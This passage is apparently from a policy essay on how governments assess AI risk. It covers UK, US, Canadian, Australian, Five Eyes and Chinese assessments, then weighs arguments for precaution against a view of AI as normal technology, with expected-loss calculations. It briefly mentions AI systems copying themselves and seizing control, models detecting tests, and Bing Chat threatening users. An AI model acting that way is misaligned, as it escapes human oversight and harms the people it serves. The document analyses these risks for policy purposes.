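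Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises the register's water scenario, in which an attacker enters the systems that run a water company's equipment and installs destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment, and recovery could take several months. Officials put the likelihood at 5–25% and the impact at "moderate", with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. A water company can use these figures for planning, but they do not show how much of the likelihood comes from AI, or whether officials would have put the attack in a lower likelihood band without AI.

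The most important change for AI is that whenever officials update the register or the classified assessment behind it, the department responsible for each risk must now produce evidence of how chronic risks affect theirs. The UK Government names AI as an example of a chronic risk. The departments responsible for cyberattack and biological attack therefore have to consider whether AI makes such attacks faster or easier. In principle, AI can now change the score of any entry, even without an entry of its own.

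This is a sensible answer to Stephen Cave's objection that AI is too general to plot as one risk beside flooding. It works well for misuse, because there is already an entry for the attack that AI might make easier, but less well for active loss of control, which has no obvious entry to modify. Officials could plan for an AI system that disrupted payments or power as they would for a digital failure or a blackout. But if the main harm was that people could no longer correct or switch off the system, no department would be responsible for noticing that the assessment had left it out.

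The public register is also deliberately incomplete. In a passage about conflict between states, officials state in the guide that they do not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas. The classified assessment may therefore contain more about AI than the public can see. The absence of a loss-of-control entry is good evidence about what officials want local planners to prepare for, but much weaker evidence about what officials believe.

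### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

In October 2026 McCallum used very different language from the year before. The caveats about Hollywood were less prominent than his claim that people have "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are" (quoted in Constantin, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, 2026). *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (Reuters, 2026) summarised him as saying that AI presented a risk in itself, as well as through the people who misuse it.

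"Actor" is a significant word for a security service to use, because MI5 assesses actors by their intentions and capabilities. A year earlier, McCallum had described "systems" that might never mean any harm. He may have chosen "actor" only because it was vivid, but analysts who took it literally would start to ask what an AI system wants and how it might try to get it. Researchers disagree about whether those questions make sense for current systems. The lack of precedent he describes is a good reason for analysts to have low confidence in any estimate, including a reassuring one, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely.

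He was more specific about misuse. AI was "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, and could produce propaganda tailored to each person. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, Constantin reported, and drones with AI added "a new twist". Reuters reported that his greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. This was the only one of these threats that had not yet happened in some form, so his greatest worry had the least evidence from MI5's own cases. An official can reasonably worry most about a rare event that would do enormous harm, but listeners have to notice that he was ranking the threats by severity.

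McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre in the same speech. He said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities" in such claims. According to Constantin, it is the third centre of its kind in MI5, after one for terrorism and one for threats from states.

The terrorism centre is the obvious model. Its analysts set the national threat level independently of ministers, on a five-step scale from "low" to "critical", and officials and venue managers know roughly what to do when it changes. A similar scale for AI would be much harder to construct. Terrorism analysts can follow known groups and count plots, and they learn fairly soon if they were wrong. AI analysts could do something similar for criminal use of models. For loss of control, they would have to rely on laboratory tests and developers' reports, and nobody agrees on which results should raise or lower the level.

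The single agreed view that McCallum wants from the centre is helpful when departments disagree because some lack information, as they may about an attacker's use of AI, but less so when everybody has the same information and specialists still disagree about what it means. One agreed sentence about loss of control could hide a dispute from the ministers who most need to know about it. The centre could avoid this by reporting the range of expert opinion and its own confidence, as the British analytic standards already allow.

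Outsiders have interpreted the centre's purpose differently. Farah Pandith, a specialist in extremism, welcomed it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), but her example was propaganda: a video with an AI-generated newsreader that Islamic State supporters broadcast after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue. She also thought McCallum had understated the role that recommendation algorithms already visibly play in radicalising young people. Pandith sees the centre mainly as a response to extremists' use of ordinary, cheap tools, whereas McCallum's remark about smarter actors suggests a much wider remit. The centre's staff will have to divide their time between these two concerns, and the published remit does not specify how.

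The latest British statement as of December 2026 is a speech by Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6. Her phrase "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" is stronger in tone than McCallum's wording of 2025, and it followed a year in which AI developers disclosed a series of incidents with their own systems. But she qualified the risks as "emerging" and "potentially" catastrophic, and gave no probability. In substance, the phrase goes little further than the text that 28 governments signed at Bletchley.

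### The United States: a rival's tool, then also a hazard

American intelligence assessments have treated AI mostly as something other countries use. How much weight they give this view, compared with a more general concern about AI, has changed from year to year.

The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment warned, in a section on disruptive technology, that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could set norms for them or prevent dangerous outcomes. In separate chapters on rival states, it described how Russia was using AI to make deepfakes and how China was experimenting with generative AI in its influence operations.

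In 2025 the agencies organised the assessment around criminal groups, terrorists and four rival states, with no separate section on technology. AI appeared mainly in the section on China. Analysts judged that Beijing almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people and support cyberattacks. The agencies dropped the general warning about technology outrunning governments. The assessment covered the question of who might win the competition over AI in some detail, but included very little about what might go wrong if an American company won.

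The Director of National Intelligence presented ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The agencies organized it by the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, beginning with the border and drug trafficking, but AI now appeared both as a tool for rivals and as a possible hazard in itself.

The statement from ODNI (2026) still presented AI as a field of rivalry, describing China as the most capable competitor and repeating the target date of 2030. It also noted that AI could help to design weapons, and that armed forces had used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. The director said that AI "will likely accelerate" the threat of cyberattack, and that attackers and defenders would both use it. In one case from August 2025, attackers used an AI tool to steal data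 from governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions and extort money from them.

In a new sentence about control, the director said it would be critical for people to keep control over their use of AI, and also over "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

The phrase about machines could mean a misaligned system that acts against its developer's wishes, which is active loss of control, or an enemy's autonomous weapons, which might be working as their owners intended. ODNI did not say in the statement which it meant. The two readings would lead to different policies. Someone worried about misaligned systems would test American models before companies release them, while someone worried about Chinese drones might want those companies to move faster.

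The statement to senators also words the two risks differently. "Will likely accelerate" is an intelligence judgement about the familiar risk, and American analysts use "likely" for probabilities of 55–80%. "It will be critical to ensure" is advice about the disputed risk, that people will lose control of AI. It doesn't estimate how likely that is, and a reader could agree with it while assigning almost any probability.

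The director said that chemical and biological warfare capabilities continued to grow but did not connect this with AI, although that connection was McCallum's greatest concern about misuse seven months later. The statement also omits AI-generated propaganda, a theme in 2024 and 2025. It covers the whole world in a few pages, so an omission does not mean the agencies found the risk to be small. The statement does show which AI risks they thought important enough for a senior official to raise in a few minutes before the committee.

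### Canada, Australia and China

Canada has published two official assessments that treat AI in almost opposite ways. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025–2026* (2024) named AI as one of the main trends in cyber threats and judged that AI was lowering barriers to entry and improving the quality and scale of attacks. The British and American cyber assessments take the same approach.

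*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight organisation, covered a much wider range of risks. The organisation's staff described 35 possible disruptions and asked a large group of experts and officials to rate how likely each was and how much harm it would do. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked among the ten most serious. Its description is closer to the passive form of the risk than to the machines escaping control that its title suggests. AI develops quickly and spreads everywhere, and society fails to keep up or to understand where people are using it. The organisation stressed that it was not making predictions.

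The Canadian exercise included a slow-moving AI risk in a ranking, which British officials had thought impractical. However, the ranking depends on a survey about a loosely defined scenario. Two participants could give "AI runs wild" the same rating while one imagined faulty benefit decisions and the other imagined a system that nobody could switch off. The result is useful as a guide to which subjects worry informed people, but it is not an estimate of the kind that the British register provides for floods.

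Australia's public warnings about AI have focused on people using it to create or worsen threats that its security service already deals with. Mike Burgess, the head of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, said in a 2024 speech that AI was likely to make radicalisation easier and faster, and that extremists abroad had already asked an AI program for advice about weapons and attacks. In his Annual Threat Assessment of 2025, he warned about disinformation and deepfakes that would erode trust in institutions.

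On 22 June 2026, both countries joined a stronger warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) called it a rare joint statement. The agencies said advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk for businesses and governments "over the coming months". They expected AI to change both attack and defence quickly, and told organisations that the risk was a matter for leaders as well as technical staff.

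This was the most urgent of the warnings and the easiest to check, because the agencies named a period short enough for readers to remember the prediction when it ended. Mishcon de Reya noted that AI had already made intrusions more efficient, so the agencies were extending a trend they could observe. Five agencies can agree more easily about attacks they have all seen, and no intelligence alliance has made a statement about loss of control with a similar timescale.

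China does not publish an equivalent of the American assessment or the British register, but its officials have written about AI risks. In September 2024 the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework also raised the possibility that future systems might acquire resources by themselves, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, included preventing loss of control among its principles.

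These passages describe active loss of control more directly than anything in the British register or the American statement of 2026. But the framework is a governance document that matches types of risk with countermeasures for developers and users, and it gives no likelihoods. A standards committee can easily include a remote possibility because it does not have to compare that risk with an earthquake or ask a provincial government to prepare for it.

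Still, the framework gives reason to doubt that governments mention loss of control only to embarrass a rival or protect their own companies, since American and Chinese officials have both named the danger despite competing over AI. Their agreement isn't independent evidence of how likely loss of control is, because officials in both countries read much of the same research and could easily share its errors.

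### What changes with the type of document

National assessments of AI differ more by type of document than by country. Cyber agencies in Britain, Canada and the Five Eyes alliance all wrote about likelihoods over short periods and had past cases to draw on. Foresight staff in London and Ottawa described society losing control of AI but declined to call this a forecast. Risk planners wanted events that someone could prepare for, so British officials divided AI risks between cyberattacks and system failures.

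A minister cannot judge how seriously a government takes loss of control by counting how often it appears, because it appears most often where including it commits the government to little. In these public documents, no government has yet given it a probability, a level of analytic confidence or a deadline. British warnings became much sharper in tone between 2025 and 2026 but gave no more information about likelihood. Later readers will be able to tell whether the cyber analysts were right, but will find it much harder to tell whether McCallum or Metreweli was.

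| Document | How officials treated AI | Main AI risks named | How they expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, 2023 (UK Government) | Chronic risk, not scored | Misinformation, lost competitiveness, cyberattack | General mention of "risks" |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025 (UK government) | Mainly a tool, also a social pressure | Cyberattack, fraud, bias, jobs; bioweapons in a diagram | "Could" and "may" |
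| MI5 speech, 2025 (McCallum) | Tool now, possible hazard later | Terrorist and state misuse, loss of control | Caveats about hype |
| UK register, 2026 (UK Government) | Chronic risk that alters other scores | Faster and easier cyberattacks | Scores for attacks, none for AI |
| MI5 speech, 2026 (Reuters, Constantin) | Tool and hazard | Bioweapons, cyberattack, propaganda, AI smarter than people | Lack of precedent |
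| US assessment, 2024 | Rival's tool and fast-spreading technology | Deepfakes, influence operations | Standard terms of likelihood |
| US assessment, 2025 | Rival's tool | Chinese leadership in AI, deception, cyberattack | Standard terms of likelihood |
| US statement, 2026 (ODNI) | Rival's tool and possible hazard | Cyberattack, weapons design, machines acting autonomously | "Likely" for cyberattack only |
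| Canadian cyber assessment, 2024 | Tool | Easier and better cyberattacks | Analysts' judgements |
| Canadian foresight report, 2024 | Hazard to society | AI spreading faster than society can adapt | Survey ratings, not a forecast |
| Australian threat assessment, 2025 | Tool | Disinformation, deepfakes | Plain warning |
| Five Eyes statement, 2026 (Mishcon de Reya) | Tool for attack and defence | Cyberattack | "Likely", within months |
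| Chinese governance framework, 2024 | Tool and hazard | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control | Possibilities without likelihoods |

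## The case for acting before the evidence is settled

Some people think ministers should act against loss of control without waiting for an official estimate of its probability. On 8 January 2026, in the debate for which the House of Lords Library wrote its briefing, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international ban. Peers used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than the best human minds. Several speakers agreed, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath called for an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). Both men thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support.

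Yoshua Bengio has reached a similar view as a scientist, and argues for it separately from the international report. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, named three kinds of catastrophe: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. When the 2026 report appeared, he told an interviewer that there was now evidence for some concerns that had been "only theoretical until this year". He added that risk management was lagging behind capabilities, which put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

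In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ask for much less, mostly rules that make developers disclose what they know. They agree with Fairfax and Bengio that a lack of proof is a poor reason to do nothing. But a disclosure rule and a global ban impose very different burdens, so an argument for one may not justify the other.

### Weak and strong precaution

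The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), a paper about possible consciousness in AI systems, summarises it as the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty should not postpone cost-effective measures. This rule does little more than remove one excuse for inaction, since a minister can accept it and still decide that a particular measure costs too much.

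The European Commission's 2000 version of the precautionary principle has more conditions. According to *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), it applies when the science is uncertain, the possible harm is serious or irreversible, and doing nothing is riskier than taking proportionate measures. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions fairly easily. The third is difficult because it requires officials to compare the risks of action and inaction, and the principle is mainly needed when they can't do that confidently.

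Under the strong version, whoever promotes a technology has to show that it is safe. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy, presents this as an alternative to managing harms after adoption, and finds that state committees had barely considered slowing or refusing AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, took the strong view in a 2023 open letter, which said that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Lord Goldsmith also took this view in the January debate, supporting a prohibition on superintelligence until people know how to control it.

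The strong version needs a standard of proof that a developer could meet. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, so at present the strong version amounts to a ban on whatever it covers. Goldsmith would accept that for superintelligence, but few people would accept it for the models that hospitals and software companies already use. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions create risks of their own, and his objection is also most damaging to this version.

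### Unequal errors

A missing safeguard could lead to a great many deaths, which is worse than the money and time wasted on a needless one. This is the argument from inductive risk, applied to a minister's decision. Bengio said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) that even a 1% chance of "something going really, really bad" was unacceptable to him.

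Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, made the same point in the second Lords debate. He cited estimates of 5% to 20% for an existential catastrophe, called them "not even near zero", and said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation. The comparison is rather loose, because airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day and a 1% risk on each would mean about a thousand crashes daily. Regulators can also count crashes to estimate the risk of flying, but they cannot do this for a catastrophe that would happen only once. However, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be far worse than all of those crashes together.

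The argument also depends on a false alarm doing little harm. Lord Patel, who opposed a moratorium, reminded peers that AI had predicted how proteins fold and that faster progress could help to explain disease. If a long moratorium delayed treatments, people would die as a result, and those deaths would be much harder to see than deaths in a disaster. Requiring developers to file a safety report unnecessarily would do far less harm than failing to require one when the risk is real. The same may also be true of a worldwide halt, but someone has to show that it is.

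### Irreversible harm and the value of keeping options open

Baroness Cass told peers that they must act "before we reach the point of no return". *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives a precise economic version of this idea by studying decisions in which one choice is permanent and better information may arrive later.

The usual illustration is a forest that a government could clear for farming. Suppose the farmland would certainly be worth 100, and the forest will turn out to be worth either 180 or nothing, with equal chances. The forest is worth 90 on average, so a government that has to decide today should clear it. If the government can wait until it learns the forest's value, it will keep the forest if it is worth 180 and otherwise clear it and get 100, for an average of 140. Waiting is worth 40 more than clearing at once, minus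 the value of any crops the land would have produced in the meantime.

Economists use the term option value, or quasi-option value, for the gain from learning before choosing. On average, choosing after learning is at least as good as choosing before. If *A* and *B* are the uncertain values of the two choices, and E is the average over what might happen, then E[max(*A*, *B*)] is never less than max(E[*A*], E[*B*]). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the 1974 model and stressed that the result does not require anyone to dislike risk. The result holds only if waiting brings information and the decision maker remains free to use it.

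For AI, the argument favours delaying any irreversible step, such as releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall these models and that users can easily remove their safeguards. Active loss of control over AI would be the extreme case of an irreversible outcome.

But the same reasoning can support delaying regulation. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes "two irreversibilities" in climate policy: governments cannot recover what they spend on cutting emissions, and the world cannot easily undo warming. Similarly, a government that shuts down an AI industry may not be able to rebuild it later. Option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, so it supports precaution only if the precaution is much easier to reverse than the harm.

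A second difficulty is more specific to AI. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not the development went ahead. That assumption can hold for a forest, which ecologists can study while it stands, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. If most of the evidence about advanced AI comes from building it, a complete halt stops much of the learning that was supposed to make waiting worthwhile.

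In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) built a mathematical model of a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. The firm cannot scale back down, and it learns about the technology both by scaling up and as time passes. It is more willing to take risks than the public is, because it captures a large share of the gains or does not bear all of the harm. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't. They proved that the regulator gets the best guarantee from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on scale that moves as evidence arrives. The intuition is that if even a risk-loving firm chooses to stay below the cap, it probably has a good reason, and the public benefits from its caution.

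A cap seems a better application of option value to AI than a halt, although the proof doesn't show where to set the cap unless the harms and benefits are known. Koh and Sanguanmoo left that to democratic deliberation. They also judged that the 2023 letter calling for a pause now looks premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. They are right about the learning, but the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against the letter. If the chance of disaster had been 10%, there would still have been a 90% chance of avoiding it.

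### Evidence that is slow to arrive and partly in private hands

The government replied in the Lords that it needed to understand the problem first. Lord Leong, answering for the government on 8 January, warned that without a shared scientific understanding ministers risked "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". Three weeks later, Baroness Foster said this amounted to "wait and see".

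Casper and colleagues think waiting is worse than it looks, because the evidence now available is not a fair sample of what there is to know. Their example is Bing Chat, an assistant Microsoft released in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. It could do no direct harm, and Microsoft fixed the faults but never published an explanation of the technical and institutional choices that produced them. Other researchers could therefore learn little from an early and fairly harmless failure.

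Companies can also have legal reasons to stay silent about dangers. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning American firms that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help an opposing lawyer in court. Unless a rule requires companies to record dangers, they may be legally safer not doing so.

Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so outsiders are usually studying systems behind the frontier. Cost also prevents independent scientists from repeating the companies' work. The cost of developing the leading models had grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

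A clean record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* had made nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues believe those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. The nine flights were some evidence of safety, but not much, because a craft with a 10% chance of failing on each flight would survive nine in a row about 39% of the time.

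Some developers accept part of this argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that waiting for conclusive evidence is not an option when the potential harms are severe. But it also acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, and it puts off addressing some risks until more is known.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They argue that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which would give governments the evidence they lack. They list 15 measures, including a register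 of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they counted nine of these fully in place in the European Union and one, an AI institute, in Britain. Bengio and colleagues report that several jurisdictions have since begun to require more disclosure.

They also answer two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers, and they reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. The second is that disclosure would lead to heavier regulation. They reply that it would do so only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence is for. The second answer is stronger. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is probably right for a form that a few rich companies fill in. Independent audits cost more and would be a burden for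 smaller developers.

Mandatory disclosure is the most persuasive part of the case for early action, and people who disagree about a moratorium can accept it. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium unenforceable but wanted ministers to consult on legally compelling companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute for testing. Baroness Neville-Jones, who thought a moratorium desirable but impossible in the short term, wanted companies to be required to report what they were doing with AI. However, disclosure does not prevent a disaster by itself, because a government that learned of a serious danger this way would still need the power and the will to act on it.

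### Tobacco and the demand for more proof

Some people who ask for more evidence do not intend to act on it. Drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies paid for research that cast doubt on the harm, publicised the doubt, and said it was too early to regulate.

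In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The next year, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues print the doctor's words beside a 1990 argument against climate policy and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against a California AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign and later broke with the company, as writing that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

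The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay and what evidence would satisfy them, but a much weaker reason to think that AI is dangerous. By 1965 scientists had compared the death rates of large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, whereas nobody has comparable data on loss of control of AI. A demand for more proof that was wrong about tobacco could still be right about another risk. Green's "always" also goes too far, since people have demanded proof of many dangers that turned out not to exist.

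Tobacco executives denied the danger in public, whereas heads of AI companies have warned of it, and peers in both debates quoted them to support their own warnings. "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried," Cass said. Executives may have their own reasons for describing their products as immensely powerful, and some oppose particular laws while warning about the technology in general. The tobacco comparison fits lobbying against specific rules better than it fits the whole industry.

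Peers preferred other precedents. Baroness Browning said that Parliament had learned about the harms of the internet "far too late", and was still debating them almost every week. Baroness Harding described Mary Warnock's committee on human embryology, which proposed in 1984 that researchers should not keep an embryo beyond 14 days. At the time, they could keep one alive for only about two. The rule has lasted 40 years, and Hunt argued that it helped British science by settling public concern. It is a good example of acting early with little disruption to research, because it prohibited something that nobody could yet do. Anyone could check the limit by counting days, but lawmakers have no equally simple measure of how close an AI system is to being uncontrollable.

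### When is waiting better?

A small calculation shows what the choice between acting and waiting depends on. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and completely prevents a harm of 100. The danger is real with probability *p*. A test will eventually settle whether the danger is real, but if it is, there is a chance *q* that the harm occurs before the result arrives.

Acting now costs the government 1, whether or not the danger is real. Waiting leads to no loss if the danger is not real. If the danger is real, which has probability *p*, there is a probability *q* that the harm of 100 comes before the test gives warning. Otherwise, the warning comes first and the government pays 1 for the precaution. The expected loss from waiting is therefore *p*(100*q* + 1 − *q*).

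When *p* is 10% and *q* is 5%, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.6, which is lower than the loss from acting. If *q* rises to 20%, the loss from waiting is about 2.1, and acting is better. The two losses are equal when *q* is about 9%. If *p* is 1% or less, acting early never has the lower expected loss, even if the test is certain to come too late.

The result changes a good deal if the precaution is worse than assumed here or easier to withdraw. The table gives the value of *q* above which acting is better.

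| Precaution | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works fully, costs 1 | 49% | 9% | 4% |
| Prevents only half the harm | Never | 18% | 8% |
| Cannot be undone, so a false alarm costs 5 | Never | 45% | 20% |
| Prevents half the harm and rules out a complete remedy later | Never | 60% | 55% |
| Easy to withdraw, so a false alarm costs 0.2 | 10% | 2% | 1% |

In the second row, the half-measure is the only measure that ever becomes available, so a government that waits for the test ends up with it too. Acting early then gains less, and the threshold roughly doubles. In the third row, the precaution continues to burden people after the test has shown that it was unnecessary. The fourth row reflects the fear that governments will entrench bad rules. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that mitigations are much easier to design once people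 know how a capability will arise. If acting now locks a government into a poor measure when a good one would have become available, then at *p* = 10% waiting is better unless the danger is more likely than not to strike first.

The last row supports process regulation. Disclosure rules cost little and a government can repeal them, so they are worth having even if the danger is fairly unlikely to arrive before the evidence does. But they fit that row only partly, because they reveal dangers and do not prevent them.

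The calculation also assumes a perfect test, which is doubtful for models that can tell when they are being tested. A test that misses the danger does as much damage as one that comes too late. If *p* is 10% and the test misses one real danger in ten, acting is slightly better than waiting even when *q* is zero, as long as the government keeps the precaution in place whatever the result.

Climate economists have done this kind of analysis with real data. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best policy if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. With realistic figures, the irreversibility of emissions usually favours acting early. Nobody has figures of that quality for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that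 a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible, which would mean a high *q*. Someone who expects gradual progress, with smaller accidents before any large one, would put *q* much lower. Two people can therefore agree that the danger has a 10% chance of being real and still disagree about whether to wait.

Bengio's refusal to accept a 1% chance also makes sense only if the harm is more than 100 times the cost of the precaution. If it is 10,000 times the cost, then at *p* = 1% it is better to act once *q* passes about 1%. Many people would rate the harm of human extinction even higher. But this reasoning runs into an old problem once the harm can be arbitrarily large.

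### Pascal's mugging

In a 2009 dialogue, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a far greater reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Pascal's mugging is now the name for the worry that tiny probabilities of vast outcomes could justify anything.

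The worked example has the same weakness. If the harm is 100 billion and its probability is one in a billion, the expected loss is 100, and a precaution that costs 1 seems worthwhile. Anyone who can imagine a sufficiently terrible disaster could then dictate policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) comes close to this result in a formal model, where a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove a long-run extinction risk that the paper describes as almost negligible.

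People who favour early action reply that the probabilities are not tiny. Strasburger's range was 5% to 20%, and Fairfax said that the head of Anthropic had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Households insure against fires, which are much less likely. If these numbers are even roughly right, the case for early action needs only ordinary reasoning about risk, and the comparison with the mugger is unfair. But the numbers are people's judgements about something without precedent, and the reply depends on those judgements being sound.

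A government could also protect itself by ignoring any danger below a minimum probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a precautionary principle of this kind for the possible suffering of AI systems. It blocks the mugger by setting a probability threshold and allowing only fairly cheap measures. But under deep uncertainty, as the paper notes, nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold a case falls on. Loss of control has the same problem. In the basic example with *q* at 20%, acting is better when *p* is above about 5%. The hypothetical advisers who put the danger at 0.1% and 2% would therefore recommend waiting, while the one who put it at 20% would recommend acting.

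The case for a measure depends on how much it would reduce the danger, so even a large probability of harm does not fully answer the worry about acting on very small probabilities. Lord Markham, a Conservative, accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10%, but he opposed a one-sided moratorium because he thought North Korea or al-Qaeda might then build superintelligence first. If a purely British ban removed one thousandth of a 10% danger, the probability would fall by 0.01 percentage points, and the harm would have to be at least 10,000 times the cost of the ban to justify it. The argument for the ban would then depend on a very small probability, even though the danger itself is not improbable. A binding agreement among the countries that build frontier AI could reduce the danger much more, and Fairfax, Hunt and Bengio all want one. Neville-Jones doubted that they would get it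 while Donald Trump was president, because she expected the United States to refuse to regulate AI and perhaps to obstruct others that tried.

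## The case against building policy on speculative risks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments can manage AI without a moratorium. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this takes neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They used "normal" to mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

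### Why slow adoption would give governments time

Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, individuals and firms decide whether to use them, and use gradually spreads through the economy as organisations change how they work. Different constraints limit the speed of each stage. A model might pass a medical exam on the day of its release, but a hospital has to buy a product built on it, test it, train staff and satisfy regulators before it affects any patients. They therefore expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

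If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, waiting is much safer than Bengio fears. People would hand authority to AI systems one organisation at a time, so small failures would probably come before large ones, and governments could respond. They also expected controlling AI systems to make up a growing share of human work.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that acting early could do serious harm. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things "much worse". Such measures tend to leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and officials, and this concentration of power would worsen the harms the paper expects from a normal technology, such as inequality.

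The weakest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that they describe only what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. A finance ministry can use a median forecast to plan its revenue, but a risk planner needs to know the worst plausible outcome. They could be right about the median even if the chance of catastrophe were 10%. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

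Slow adoption also protects people from some risks more than others. Passive loss of control would have to spread through many organisations, so slow adoption is a good reason to expect warning of it. There is little reason to expect the same warning of misuse, because criminals don't have to go through a formal procurement process before using a model. Slow adoption also doesn't help much with active loss of control inside an AI company, since the company that builds a model is usually the first to use it.

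### The 2026 revision and the case for resilience

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a new research organisation called STABL, revises part of this view. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of sudden, explosive progress and saw no need to plan for them. With Bommasani, they now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development, and they want early warning of it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects on society.

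Kapoor and colleagues doubt that current AI systems can do open-ended AI research. Most tests use tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, and AI has improved rapidly on those. But when they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. To their credit, they plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which could show that they were wrong.

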